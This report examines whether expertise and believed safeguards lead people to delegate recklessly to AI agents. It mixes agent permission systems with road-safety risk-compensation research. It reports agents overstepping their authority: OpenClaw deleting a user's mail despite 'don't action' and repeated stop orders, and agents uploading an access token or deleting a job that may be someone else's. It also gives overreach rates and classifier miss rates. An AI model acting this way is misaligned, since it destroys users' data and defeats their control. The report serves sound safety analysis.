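# Do expertise and safeguards make people delegate recklessly to AI agents?

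## What people hand over to an AI agent, and when that is reckless

An AI agent is software that takes actions for its user, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Most agents combine a large language model, which selects the next action, with ordinary programs that carry it out. Users must decide what the agent may read, change, send or delete, and how closely to check its work. They might take more risk than they should in these decisions if they believe safeguards will catch any mistake or, less obviously, if they know a lot about AI.

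An incident from February 2026 seems to involve both expertise and safeguards. Summer Yue is a director of alignment at Meta, where she works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and connects to mail, calendars and chat apps. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), she described asking the agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting mail without her approval. A screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what was going on, then ordering it to stop in three different wordings over the next three minutes while commands to clear out old mail kept running. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and killed the processes there.

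Yue said the same routine had worked well on a small "toy" inbox. The real one was far bigger, and its contents filled the agent's context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. OpenClaw then compacted the text into a shorter version that left out the instruction to wait. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* collects her replies to people who asked how this could happen to a safety specialist. Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said she "got overconfident" after weeks of success on the toy inbox. But she had taken some care, deleting every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's configuration files beforehand. The damage is also a little unclear, since Windows Central reports hundreds of deleted emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to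 delete.

The main problem with Yue's story as evidence is that it is so newsworthy. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, put the views of Yue's post at close to 10 million and asked what hope there was for everyone else. Few people would have read the post if someone outside the field had written it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 experts and 100,000 other people give an agent access to their inbox, and that 1% of each group loses mail, which is 10 experts and 1,000 others. If half of the experts' losses reach the news but only one in a thousand of the others' do, readers see five stories about experts and one about anyone else, even though both groups faced the same risk.

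We also cannot know what Yue would have done without the instruction. If she would have kept the agent away from the real inbox, trust in the safeguard was part of the cause. But she might have connected it anyway after those good weeks. She herself cited the good weeks, not her professional knowledge, as the reason. There are also anecdotes of skilled people being cautious. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes James Wilson, a technology editor who calls himself "relatively highly skilled" and is not comfortable running such agents without first isolating them.

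### What the user decides

Agents have controls because they can do damage. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering article about the company's coding agent, lists four ways this can happen: the agent pursues the user's goal beyond what the user authorised (overeagerness), it misjudges what an action will affect, an attacker redirects it with text planted in a file or web page (prompt injection), or the model has a goal of its own. Anthropic's internal incident log has several cases of overeagerness. In one, the agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

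Overreach, meaning any action beyond what the user asked for, can look harmless. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gives the examples of an agent that phones the airport unasked and one that reads bank transactions to help with a travel budget. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested four models in 6,864 runs, and the agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of them. They did so more often under ordinary task pressures (23.5%) than under malicious injections (17.6%). The test environment deliberately keeps an unauthorised path open, so the rate in everyday use could be quite different.

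Limiting what an agent can access is the most basic control, because no later error can affect an account the agent cannot reach. The limit does not protect anything within the agent's reach, so an agent allowed to delete mail can delete all of it. Users have a strong incentive to grant wide access because, as Krebs on Security points out, OpenClaw is most useful with complete access to its user's digital life. The same article describes Willison's rule of thumb that an agent gives attackers what they need to steal private data if it can see that data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally, even if each permission looks harmless alone.

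Within that scope, the user can insist on approving each action. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a Manual mode, which asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. This can stop any kind of bad action, including kinds that nobody foresaw, if the user reads and understands the request, but users often don't. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex who approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they lack expertise, are tired or both. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of requests.

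A standing rule sets a whole class of actions to allow, ask or deny in advance. It usually matches a command's wording rather than its effect, which is a weakness. In OpenAI's internal traffic, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". That is close to allowing everything, because a Python script can do nearly anything its user can. People may also decide little in advance. When Yan had 35 people without software backgrounds write four rules each, they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, so they would still have to decide when the agent was about to act.

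Yue's instruction was not a rule in this sense. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and sorted them partly by enforcement. The systems range from those where ordinary code checks each action and gives the same answer every time to those with no enforcement mechanism, which rely entirely on the agent's best effort to comply. An instruction in a chat belongs at the latter end. Anthropic warns of this failure in *Permission modes*, part of its Claude Code documentation: compaction can remove the message in which a user stated a boundary, so anyone who wants a hard guarantee should write a deny rule.

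OpenClaw has enforced controls too. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, a command runs on the host machine only if a policy and a list of allowed commands both permit it and, optionally, the user approves it. But in a May 2026 version of that documentation, commands run without approval by default, though the user can tighten this. We can't infer from that how Yue had set up OpenClaw in February.

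With auto-approve on, an agent acts without asking the user first. The setting provides no protection by itself, and its danger depends mainly on whether the agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach or damage. In Codex, OpenAI treats sandboxing and approval as separate layers, one for what the agent can technically do and one for when it must ask. An agent that never asks feels the same to the user whether it is confined to a sandbox or has full access to a laptop, because no prompts appear in either case.

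A sandbox can contain damage from every cause on Anthropic's list, because it works regardless of why the agent did something. But it does not protect what is inside it. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can still delete the user's working directory. A sandbox on a laptop also does little to protect a remote mailbox once the user has given the agent the login and a network connection. Useful work tends to require such access outside the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 had to go outside it.

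In automated review, a second model checks the agent's actions instead of the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier blocks actions it judges dangerous, although file reads and routine edits within the project mostly skip this review. When Anthropic tested an early version, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated an earlier remark by the user as consent. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Anthropic describes auto mode as a large improvement for someone who was skipping all checks and arguably a step down for someone who was reading every request carefully, which seems right.

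Users don't always deliberately choose what they hand over. Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode, so a user who changes nothing has handed over most approvals. When Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, they found no way to set any permission policy for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode.

### Believed protection and kinds of expertise

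A perceived safeguard is the protection that a user believes is in place. Yue believed that the agent would wait, but the actual protection was one sentence in a text that the software could shorten. Users can also have protection they don't know about. Readers told Yue afterwards that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop" message, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. If so, she had a safeguard that she did not know how to trigger, since each of her orders contained other words. People decide what to grant an agent based on the protection they perceive, but the damage depends on the actual protection. If a study changes both at once, researchers cannot tell whether people are responding to their beliefs or to real safety.

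People use "expertise" to mean at least four things. The first is technical knowledge of how AI systems work, such as what compaction does to a long conversation. The second is experience using agents, from which users learn which errors are common but very little about an error that occurs once in a thousand tasks. The third is skill in the domain of the task, which lets an accountant spot a wrong ledger entry without ever having heard of a context window. The fourth is confidence in one's own knowledge, which can grow whether or not any of the other three does.

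The four can have opposite effects on delegation. The same person might insist on a sandbox because they understand prompt injection, yet switch off approval prompts after 200 uneventful hours. Yue had the technical knowledge and a few weeks of practice with this workflow, and she named confidence as the fault. Evidence that "experts" delegate more freely therefore means little until we know which of the four the researchers measured.

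### When delegation is reckless

In this report, delegation is reckless when users give an agent more freedom than they would if they knew the true risk, or when they ignore the risks they impose on other people. Users can be reckless in the second way even if they estimate the risk correctly.

Giving an agent more freedom is not reckless in itself. Suppose a developer copies some code into a throwaway container with no passwords or network access, then turns off every approval prompt. The agent has more freedom than before, but the worst it can do is damage the copy.

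An increase in total harm does not by itself make delegation reckless. Suppose someone gives an agent 10 tasks a week, each with a 1% chance of a harmful error. They can expect 0.1 errors a week. A new safeguard halves the chance to 0.5%, but they now hand over 40 tasks and can expect 0.2 errors. Expected harm has doubled, and the extra delegation has cancelled the safeguard's entire safety benefit. The share of that benefit lost to extra delegation is called the offset. But if this person knows the odds, bears the losses and values the extra 30 tasks more than avoiding the extra errors, they have made a sensible trade.

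Giving an AI agent a permission can be reckless even if the permission is narrow and no harm results. In one case in Anthropic's log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job" on a computing cluster. The agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's, and tried to delete it. A user who knew that this happened now and then, and left the agent running because the lost work would probably be a colleague's, would be reckless even in a week when nothing went wrong.

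Delegation is reckless in this sense if the person would not have done it knowing the true risk. Calling it reckless is not a judgment of character, and a bad outcome does not prove it. If the chance of losing the instruction had been one in 100,000, Yue might reasonably have connected the inbox anyway and been unlucky. She called it a "rookie mistake", which suggests that she would not have connected it if she had known the real odds, whatever they were. For most users, the only way to find out is to tell them the actual failure rate and see whether they withdraw the permission.

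That leaves two claims to test. The first is that believing in safeguards makes people delegate recklessly. This means they give agents more freedom or check them less because they feel protected, and either go further than they would if they knew how much protection they had or push the added risk onto others. The second is that knowing AI well makes people more likely to delegate recklessly. Either claim could be false even if people who feel protected, or who know AI well, do give agents more freedom. People who feel protected may be right to do so, and experts may do so because they can tell where it is safe.

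## How a safeguard can lead a careful person to take more risk

Long before AI agents, researchers suspected that people respond to safety measures by taking more risk. Gibson and Crooks argued in 1938 that better brakes would not in themselves make driving safer, because drivers would learn the new stopping distance and keep only the same relative margin as before. Taking more risk because one feels better protected is usually called risk compensation. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) reviews theories of this behaviour, including the two most relevant here. The economist Sam Peltzman treated compensation as a trade-off that a sensible driver might make. The psychologist Gerald Wilde thought that people adjust their behaviour to keep risk at a target level, much as a thermostat holds a temperature.

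### Peltzman's trade and Wilde's thermostat

Peltzman studied the safety devices that the US government made compulsory in new cars in the 1960s, including seat belts and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would be 20% higher without them, but assumed that people would drive a safer car in the same way. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) argued that the rules had made accidents less harmful to drivers and so encouraged them to take more risk. In a journal article from the same year, quoted in LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, he described drivers as having to give up some safety to get more "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and so on. In a safer car, they give up less safety for each bit of extra speed, so they tend to choose more intensity, just as people tend to buy more of something when its price falls.

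The driver in this argument is careful. The economist David Henderson gives a reverse example in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. When his young daughter wanted to unbuckle her seat belt to reach a book, he slowed from about 65 or 70 mph to 55 and watched the road more closely.

Peltzman's argument does not establish how large the response will be. He estimated that drivers had cancelled virtually all of the rules' benefit. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he now calls that research "primitive" and says that his critics dispute the size of the effect in particular cases, not the basic theory. But a rational driver could offset the benefit completely. In LibreTexts' worked example, intensity equals the car's safety multiplied by the accident risk the driver accepts, and the driver's satisfaction equals intensity multiplied by the chance of not having an accident.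 The driver's best choice is a 50% risk (unrealistically high, to make the graph readable). If the car becomes twice as safe, an engineer would expect the risk to fall to 25%, but the driver's best choice is still 50%, now with twice the intensity. A driver with other preferences would keep some of the extra safety.

Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, explained in *Safety Incentive Programmes* and a companion article (Wilde, 2011), holds that people accept a certain level of risk in exchange for the benefits of what they are doing. They compare this target with the risk they perceive, and become more or less careful until the two match. Accidents affect how much risk people perceive, so when accidents increase, the survivors become more cautious. Better brakes or wider roads can therefore change the accident rate only temporarily. Lowering it permanently requires reducing how much risk people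 want to take, and Wilde favoured doing this by rewarding them for periods without accidents.

Wilde illustrates this with an imaginary cigarette that is half as deadly. Smokers would smoke twice as much, fewer would quit and some non-smokers would start. Deaths from smoking would rise, but people would then cut down on other unhealthy habits, so the total death rate from their lifestyle would stay essentially the same.

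The two theories differ mainly in how much compensation they predict. Peltzman thought it could be trivial or substantial, depending on how much people value the extra activity. Wilde expected it to be virtually complete in the long run, whatever the activity, unless people's target level of risk changes. His claim is also about accidents per hour of activity or per person, not per mile. If an AI agent made half as many errors per action and people handed over twice as many actions, the total number of errors would stay the same, as Wilde predicts, even though the agent had improved. We therefore can't tell from a company's figure for harmful actions per thousand whether its users are compensating. We would need to know how much harm each user suffers or causes over time.

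Wilde's strong claim is hard to defend. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, compares debating it to debating whether the earth is flat, since the risks of driving differ enormously between roads and between decades. Vrolix also reports the complaint that Wilde never says how to measure the target. Without a measurement, a defender can explain any fall in accidents by saying the target must have fallen. One part of the theory still seems worth keeping. Wilde accepts that actual risk can stay above the target if people consistently underestimate the risk, just as a thermometer that always reads low leaves a house too warm. Someone who overrates the safeguards on an AI agent could likewise take more risk than they intend.

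### A small model of delegation

The harm that someone can expect from an agent over some period, say a week, is

expected harm = a · p · (1 − s) · L

where a is the number of actions the agent takes without the user reviewing them, p is the chance that an action is harmful, s is the share of harmful actions that the safeguard stops, and L is the loss from each one that gets through. If we count harm in units of L, it is simply the expected number of harmful actions that get through.

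Suppose a user lets an agent take 100 unreviewed actions a week and one in 1,000 is harmful. Without a safeguard, the user can expect 0.1 harmful actions a week, or one every ten weeks. A safeguard that stops 80% of harmful actions cuts this to 0.02 if the user changes nothing. If the user moves to 300 actions a week, it rises to 0.06, which undoes half the reduction. At 500 actions it is back to 0.1, and beyond that the user can expect more harm than before the safeguard existed.

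The formula for the offset is

offset = (actual harm − harm if behaviour had not changed) ÷ (harm before − harm if behaviour had not changed)

At 300 actions, the offset is (0.06 − 0.02) ÷ (0.1 − 0.02), or 50%. Evans uses nearly the same measure. He writes the actual safety change as (1 + f) times the change engineers expect, so the offset is −f. He prefers the neutral term "human behavior feedback" because people sometimes respond to a safety measure by becoming more careful, which makes the offset negative. Fastening a seat belt might remind a driver that crashes happen, for example, and a permission request could conceivably work the same way.

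To see what a sensible user would do, we need to know what the extra actions are worth. Suppose that one more action brings a benefit of k · a^(−η). Here k sets the overall scale and η (eta) sets how quickly the value of further actions declines, since people presumably hand over the most useful work first. If η is 1, the 200th action is worth half as much as the 100th. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. The user keeps adding actions until the benefit of the next one equals the loss they expect from it:

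k · a^(−η) = p · (1 − ŝ) · L

The hat on ŝ marks it as the share of harmful actions that the user believes the safeguard stops, which may differ from s. Solving for a gives

a = [k ÷ (p · (1 − ŝ) · L)]^(1/η)

If the user's belief is correct, ŝ equals s, and putting this a into the formula for expected harm gives harm proportional to (1 − s)^(1 − 1/η). So as the safeguard improves, harm falls if η is above 1, stays constant if η is 1, and rises if η is below 1. The table shows what happens when our user, who chose 100 actions without a safeguard, gets one that stops 80% of harmful actions and knows that it does.

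| η | Unreviewed actions per week | Expected harm per week | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 224 | 0.045 | 31% |
| 1 | 500 | 0.1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2,500 | 0.5 | 600% |

This is ordinary price theory, with the expected loss from an action as its price and total harm as the user's total spending. As Henderson points out about cars, people buy more when a price falls, but they spend more in total only if their demand is elastic, meaning that it responds more than proportionally to the price. Wilde in effect expects every activity to behave like the middle row.

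Nobody knows η for AI agents, and it probably varies a lot between tasks. The user may also run out of things to delegate. If this user has only 150 actions to delegate each week, harm cannot exceed 0.03 and the offset cannot exceed 12.5%, however safe the agent seems. A developer with a long backlog would take much longer to reach that kind of limit.

The model holds p and L fixed, so it leaves out the risk a user adds by giving the agent access to something more valuable or more difficult. After Summer Yue moved her agent from a toy inbox to her real one, an error could destroy real mail, and the size of the inbox made an error more likely. These changes arguably mattered more than the number of actions.

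The model is useful for judging whether delegation is reckless, because that depends on what a user would have chosen if they had known the true risk. It is less useful for predicting what users will do, since people don't solve equations before they click "allow". Evans raises this objection to the same kind of model in driving, pointing out that people who have just waited for a slow lift and ambled to their cars are hardly weighing a few saved seconds against the risk of death.

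### When more harm is a mistake

In the bottom row of the table, harm rises fivefold even though the person makes no mistake, because each extra action is worth at least as much as its expected harm. At the workshop where Peltzman first presented his results, Henderson argued that driving more intensely is itself a benefit, since it saves time. Peltzman was asking whether the rules had achieved their goal of reducing deaths, not whether drivers were better off.

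Suppose η is 1 and the user thinks the safeguard stops 95% of harmful actions, when it really stops 80%. Each action seems to carry a twentieth of its original risk, so the user goes from delegating 100 actions a week to 2,000. They expect 0.1 harmful actions a week, as before, but get 0.4. If they had known the true rate, they would have stopped at 500 actions, so the other 1,500 are reckless delegation.

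With the correct belief, the user's extra 400 actions are worth about 0.16 L a week, so the safeguard is valuable even though it hasn't reduced harm. With the mistaken belief, the user takes 1,900 extra actions worth about 0.30 L, but the extra harm is also 0.30 L, so the user gains almost nothing from the safeguard.

With η at 1, expected harm in this example is 0.1 × (1 − s) ÷ (1 − ŝ), so it rises above its starting level whenever ŝ is greater than s. Klebelsberg's 1982 theory, which Vrolix summarises, has much the same rule: traffic becomes less safe when people's feeling of safety grows by more than their actual safety. The same error also raises expected harm more when the safeguard is better. Believing s is 65% when it is 50% raises harm from 0.1 to 0.14, but believing it is 95% when it is 80% raises harm to 0.4.

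A user can also underestimate the safeguard. If they think it stops only 50%, they choose 200 actions and harm falls to 0.04, but they pass up 300 actions that would have been worth the risk. So we can't tell from a rise or fall in harm whether people have judged the risk well. To find out, researchers have to measure what users believe about the safeguard and compare it with what the safeguard does.

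Experience might correct the mistake, as Wilde's feedback loop implies. The overconfident user with 2,000 actions has about a 67% chance of a week without harm. If they had been right about the safeguard, the chance would be about 90%, so they can learn very little from one week without harm. Over ten weeks, they should expect about four harmful actions instead of one, which is enough to make most people suspicious if they notice the harm. They will probably notice a deleted folder, but they may not notice private data sent to the wrong place.

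Some false beliefs about a safeguard may come from its name. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) object to the name of Verifiable Intent, a standard that Mastercard and Google released for purchases made by agents. It uses cryptography to tie a purchase to limits that a person authorised, such as the amount, merchant and time window. It can't establish that the purchase is what the person wanted, and it isn't presented as doing so. Someone who took the name literally would still have too high a ŝ for purchases that stay within the limits but aren't what they wanted.

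### Harm that falls on other people

So far the user has borne the whole loss. Now suppose that each harmful action causes the same loss to the user as to their colleagues, that the user ignores the colleagues' share, and that the user lets the agent take 100 actions, as before. The user then sets up a backup that prevents 80% of their own losses but none of their colleagues', perhaps because it can restore local files but can't recall a message. With η at 1, the user lets the agent take 500 actions. Their own expected loss stays the same, but their colleagues' becomes five times as large. Peltzman thought something similar had happened on the roads, with some drivers' and passengers' lives saved but more pedestrians killed.

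This user may know exactly how well the backup works, so telling them the true figure would not change what they delegate. To reduce the risk, they would have to bear some of their colleagues' losses, or someone else would have to limit what they can delegate. *Delegation Rights* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model of who controls an agent's access to online accounts. In the model, giving control to users instead of platforms encourages investment in useful agents but generally leaves too little incentive to reduce risks to safety, privacy and third parties. Payments between the parties, liability rules or certification could supply the missing incentive.

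Economists use the term moral hazard for situations where one party has both the incentive and the ability to shift costs onto another. Bhatia and Neuman suspect that it could affect agent developers as well as users. They argue that if undoing an agent's mistakes becomes easy and reliable, developers will have less reason to check beforehand that an action matches what the user wanted. They have not tested this hypothesis.

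They also describe a case in which a safeguard costs the user money. An agent pays a holding deposit on a flat, and the letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor correctly stops the process, and the user loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy. The model above assumes that stopping an action causes no loss, so it somewhat overstates the benefit of safeguards.

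### When to expect compensation

People don't compensate for every safety measure by taking more risk. In a 2000 lecture on injury prevention, James Hedlund offered a rule of thumb that people are unlikely to compensate unless four conditions all hold: they notice the measure, it affects them, they have a motive to change their behaviour, and they are free to do so.

Some safeguards on AI agents are easy to notice, and others are hidden. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) describes how 35 people who develop agent products deal with risk. Seven had users confirm, approve or revise the agent's actions, which users would readily notice. Eight limited the tools an agent could use and 15 fixed some of its actions or outputs in advance, but a user might never learn of either. Even visible limits may mean little to users, because existing systems mostly define permissions in developers' terms, such as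 tools and arguments, as Yan points out. Evans knew of no case in which drivers measurably responded to a safety change they couldn't see. If users of agents are similar, they will compensate more for a named mode that is publicly announced than for an unannounced improvement to the filter behind it.

A safeguard can change people's behavior by making an activity easier or by making it feel safer. Claude Code's auto mode could do both, because its classifier replaces most approval requests. Someone who delegates more after switching it on may feel protected, or may just like having fewer interruptions. The extra delegation is risk compensation only if it comes from feeling protected, which can't be determined by counting delegated actions.

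How much people compensate probably also depends on the kind of protection. Drivers seem to compensate more for devices that prevent crashes than for devices that make crashes less harmful. One explanation Vrolix reports is that drivers get immediate feedback from better brakes but usually none from an airbag. By analogy, users should compensate more for a classifier that blocks bad actions than for a backup, but the analogy is weak because people may undo an agent's work every day, while drivers rarely experience an airbag deploying. If they do, Bhatia and Neuman's worry about easy recovery could apply to users too.

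The motive to take more risk is often strong. One practitioner interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software engineering agents, said that everyone knows the danger but "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". This is a poor example of compensation, because these people weren't relying on a safeguard. Someone who already delegates everything they can has little more to delegate, so they would keep most of the benefit of a new safeguard. We should expect careful people to compensate most, because fear of damage has been holding them back.

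Most people who run an agent on their own computer can widen its access, approve whole classes of actions or stop reading its requests whenever they like. Developers can restrict some of these choices. In *The Perils of Agency*, some tied an agent's access to data to the user's own role, so that nobody could use the agent to get data they weren't authorised to see. But Wilde warns that when a programme rewards one kind of safe behaviour, people may become less careful in other ways. A user who can't give an agent more access can still give it more tasks or check its work less closely.

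## What seat belts, helmets and anti-lock brakes did to behaviour

Researchers have studied risk compensation mainly in driving, where governments have counted deaths for decades and repeatedly made cars safer. Their findings range from no measurable change in driving after seat belt laws to a trial in which anti-lock brakes did not reduce taxi accidents. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in method, but people also seem to change their behaviour more when they can feel a safeguard working.

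### Seat belts and the people outside the car

As Streff explains in *Driving Safety and Safety Engineering* (1986), Peltzman (1975) first related annual US road death rates for 1947–1965 to driving speed, alcohol consumption, the amount of driving by young people, income, the cost of medical care and car repairs, and a time trend. He used these relationships to predict deaths from 1966 to 1972, after the new safety rules, and attributed any gap between predicted and actual deaths to the rules. He found essentially no gap. The result he held most confidently was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023).

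This method needs a good prediction of how many people would have died without the rules. Peltzman estimated the influence of six variables from only 19 annual figures. Anything else that made roads more dangerous after 1965 would also have made the rules look worse. The statistician H. C. Joksch soon objected that the variables were correlated with each other, which biased the estimates. Robertson (1977) noted in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* that other researchers had found large reductions in deaths among people in cars.

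Peltzman had one piece of more direct evidence, that cars with the new devices were in a disproportionate number of accidents. Streff considers this perhaps Peltzman's most convincing result. But those cars were also newer, and their owners may have driven further or differently for reasons unrelated to the devices.

A better test looks at people whom seat belts don't directly protect, such as pedestrians and cyclists. If belts make drivers careless, more of these people should die when more drivers buckle up. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, applied this test to all 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Nearly every state adopted a belt law in that period, but at different times, so they could compare states with and without a law in the same year. They also had figures for how many people wore belts. Laws raised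 belt use by about 22 percentage points if police could stop a driver just for being unbelted, and by about 11 points if police needed another reason.

Cohen and Einav's results depend heavily on how they account for the fact that people may buckle up because driving is dangerous. In a simple comparison, a 10% rise in belt use goes with a 1.5% rise in deaths outside the car, which looks like risk compensation. When they compare each state only with itself over time, the same rise goes with a 1.1% fall. They then isolate the part of belt use that the laws caused, since a new law makes people buckle up whether or not the roads have become more dangerous. The result is a fall of 0.4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They argue that some earlier researchers accepted Peltzman's theory because they had not accounted for the effect of danger on belt use.

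The same problem would affect a survey of people who use AI agents. If people with sandboxes report more accidents, it may be because people who run dangerous tasks are more likely to set up a sandbox.

Cohen and Einav's estimate of how seat belt use affects deaths outside the car is indistinguishable from zero, but that does not rule out a real effect. They estimate that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save about 1,500 lives a year in one version of their model and 3,000 in another. In the version with the lower figure, the margin of error allows up to about 280 extra deaths a year among people outside the car. Drivers could therefore be undoing up to a fifth of the benefit by endangering pedestrians and cyclists, but probably not more.

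That limit doesn't cover extra risks that drivers impose only on themselves and other people in cars, for example by speeding on a motorway with no pedestrians. The US government expected the same increase in belt use to save 5,536 lives, so the laws seem to save between 27% and 54% as many lives as officially forecast. Compensation of this kind could explain some of the shortfall, but so could an error in the forecast, and the study can't separate the two. When Cohen and Einav looked at the number of accidents in 17 states over six years, they found no significant change, although police records of minor accidents are unreliable.

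*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced these results and added 22 years of data. It estimates that the stricter laws cut deaths in cars by 5% to 9%. Most of its models show no change in deaths outside the car, but a few show a rise, including one that gives populous states more weight and looks at states that moved from the weaker kind of law to the stricter kind. Drivers may still have compensated a little, but not enough to offset the laws' whole benefit.

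Older studies disagree more. Cohen and Einav list two that found more deaths among people outside the car after belt laws. They also cite a study of New Jersey, which found that accidents became less deadly but more common, as Peltzman would predict. But that study only compared the state before and after one law, so some other change at the time could have produced the same pattern.

### Streff's go-karts

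None of these researchers could tell whether a particular person drove differently with a belt on. Streff, who published the study with his supervisor E. Scott Geller in 1988, tested this with go-karts on an oval clay track. Fifty-six psychology students drove two 15-lap sessions with a break between them. He randomly assigned them to wear a belt in both sessions, in neither, in only the first or in only the second. He told them it was not a contest and asked them to drive quickly but at a comfortable speed.

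In the first session, belted students drove no faster than unbelted ones. Everyone got faster with practice, but students who put on a belt for the second session sped up significantly more than students who had worn one all along. Streff's variance table implies that lap times fell by roughly 9% for the students who added a belt, compared with 5% for those who were always belted.

This experiment is rather weak evidence of risk compensation, though other researchers often cite it as proof. The most natural comparison for students who buckled up halfway through is with students who never did, since both groups started without a belt. The never-belted group's lap times fell by 7%, and the difference between the two groups was not significant. The students who buckled up had also been the slowest group in the first session, so they may have had more room to improve. Students who took their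 belts off said they felt less safe, but they did not slow down.

Streff himself doubted that the effect was strong enough to matter on real roads. The bumpy track kept the belt tight, so the students could constantly feel it, while drivers on a smooth road barely notice theirs. Two-thirds of the students also said they drove fast because it was exciting or fun, whereas most people drive to work mainly for other reasons.

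Vrolix's review describes a more realistic experiment, in which Wiel Janssen had drivers follow a 105 km motorway route in the Netherlands. Vrolix reports that people who did not normally wear a belt drove faster when made to wear one. In a follow-up, new belt wearers were still driving faster and were also following other cars more closely. This suggests that the change can persist after people get used to wearing a belt, at least in those who had chosen not to wear one before.

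### Why comparisons within and between people can disagree

Streff compared the speeds of belted and unbelted drivers, and also tested whether the same driver sped up after putting a belt on. He found an effect only in the second, within-person comparison, which can happen for several reasons.

His own explanation is that people may need to have driven without a belt recently to notice how much safer they feel with one. In the first session, belted students rated their safety at 5.68 on a seven-point scale and unbelted students at 5.21, but the difference was not significant. In the second session, when half the students had just switched conditions, the ratings were 6.00 and 5.01, a significant difference.

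Streff's between-person comparison may also have had too few students to detect a real effect. People differ in how fast they like to drive, and these differences can hide the effect of a belt. A within-person comparison removes them by comparing each driver with themselves. With the variances Streff reports, a comparison between groups would need four or five times as many students to detect an effect of the same size.

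Within-person comparisons have problems too. People improve with practice, which is why Streff needed groups that didn't switch. They may also guess what the experimenter is looking for when they're given a belt halfway through. And the effect could be brief, since people eventually stop noticing the contrast with driving unbelted.

ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, an article in a workplace safety magazine, argues that only a within-person comparison can properly test risk compensation. It gives a good example of how comparisons between groups can mislead. Between 1970 and 1978, deaths fell sharply in countries that introduced seat belt laws, but they fell even more in countries without them. The article goes too far, though, because if researchers randomly give some people a safeguard and wait a year, the difference between the groups fairly measures how the safeguard has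 changed behaviour, even if nobody remembers life without it. For a policy that will last for decades, that is arguably the more useful measure.

The distinction matters for AI agents because only some users have worked without a given safeguard. If Streff is right about contrast, someone who turns on Claude Code's auto mode after months of approving every command will feel much safer than before. A new user whose first session starts in auto mode has nothing to compare it with and may just think that this is what agents are like. A study of only one of these groups could easily mislead us about the other.

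### Anti-lock brakes

When a driver brakes too hard, the wheels can lock, and the car slides without responding to the steering wheel. Anti-lock brakes prevent this by releasing and reapplying the brake pressure many times a second. They worked very well when expert drivers used them on test tracks, so researchers expected them to prevent many crashes.

*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes the best trial, in which Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with and without anti-lock brakes. According to Vrolix, the cars were otherwise identical, and the researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and driving data in 1985 and 1986. Taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers also went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately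 and got into more situations where someone had to react quickly to avoid a collision. In a further year of data, the two groups had about the same number of accidents overall, but the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

This taxi trial is the strongest evidence for risk compensation on the road. Random assignment rules out the possibility that reckless drivers chose the better brakes, and the researchers measured both accidents and the driving that could explain them. Riskier driving appears to have fully offset the brakes' effect on accidents. But serious accidents are rare even in a taxi fleet, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Taxi drivers also have more opportunity and more reason than most drivers to use better brakes to save time, because they spend all day in traffic and presumably earn more if they finish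 trips sooner.

Vrolix describes two smaller studies with similar findings. Sagberg and colleagues filmed taxis between Oslo and its airport. Those with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front by 2.2 seconds and those without by 2.8 seconds, a difference of about 13 metres at 80 km/h. The researchers did not assign the brakes, so the drivers could have differed in other ways. In Grant and Smiley's Canadian study of 81 people on a test course, those who had seen how much extra control the brakes gave them drove faster around curves and accelerated harder than those who had not. This suggests that drivers respond to what they believe about a safeguard as well as to the safeguard itself, which is the distinction most relevant to AI agents.

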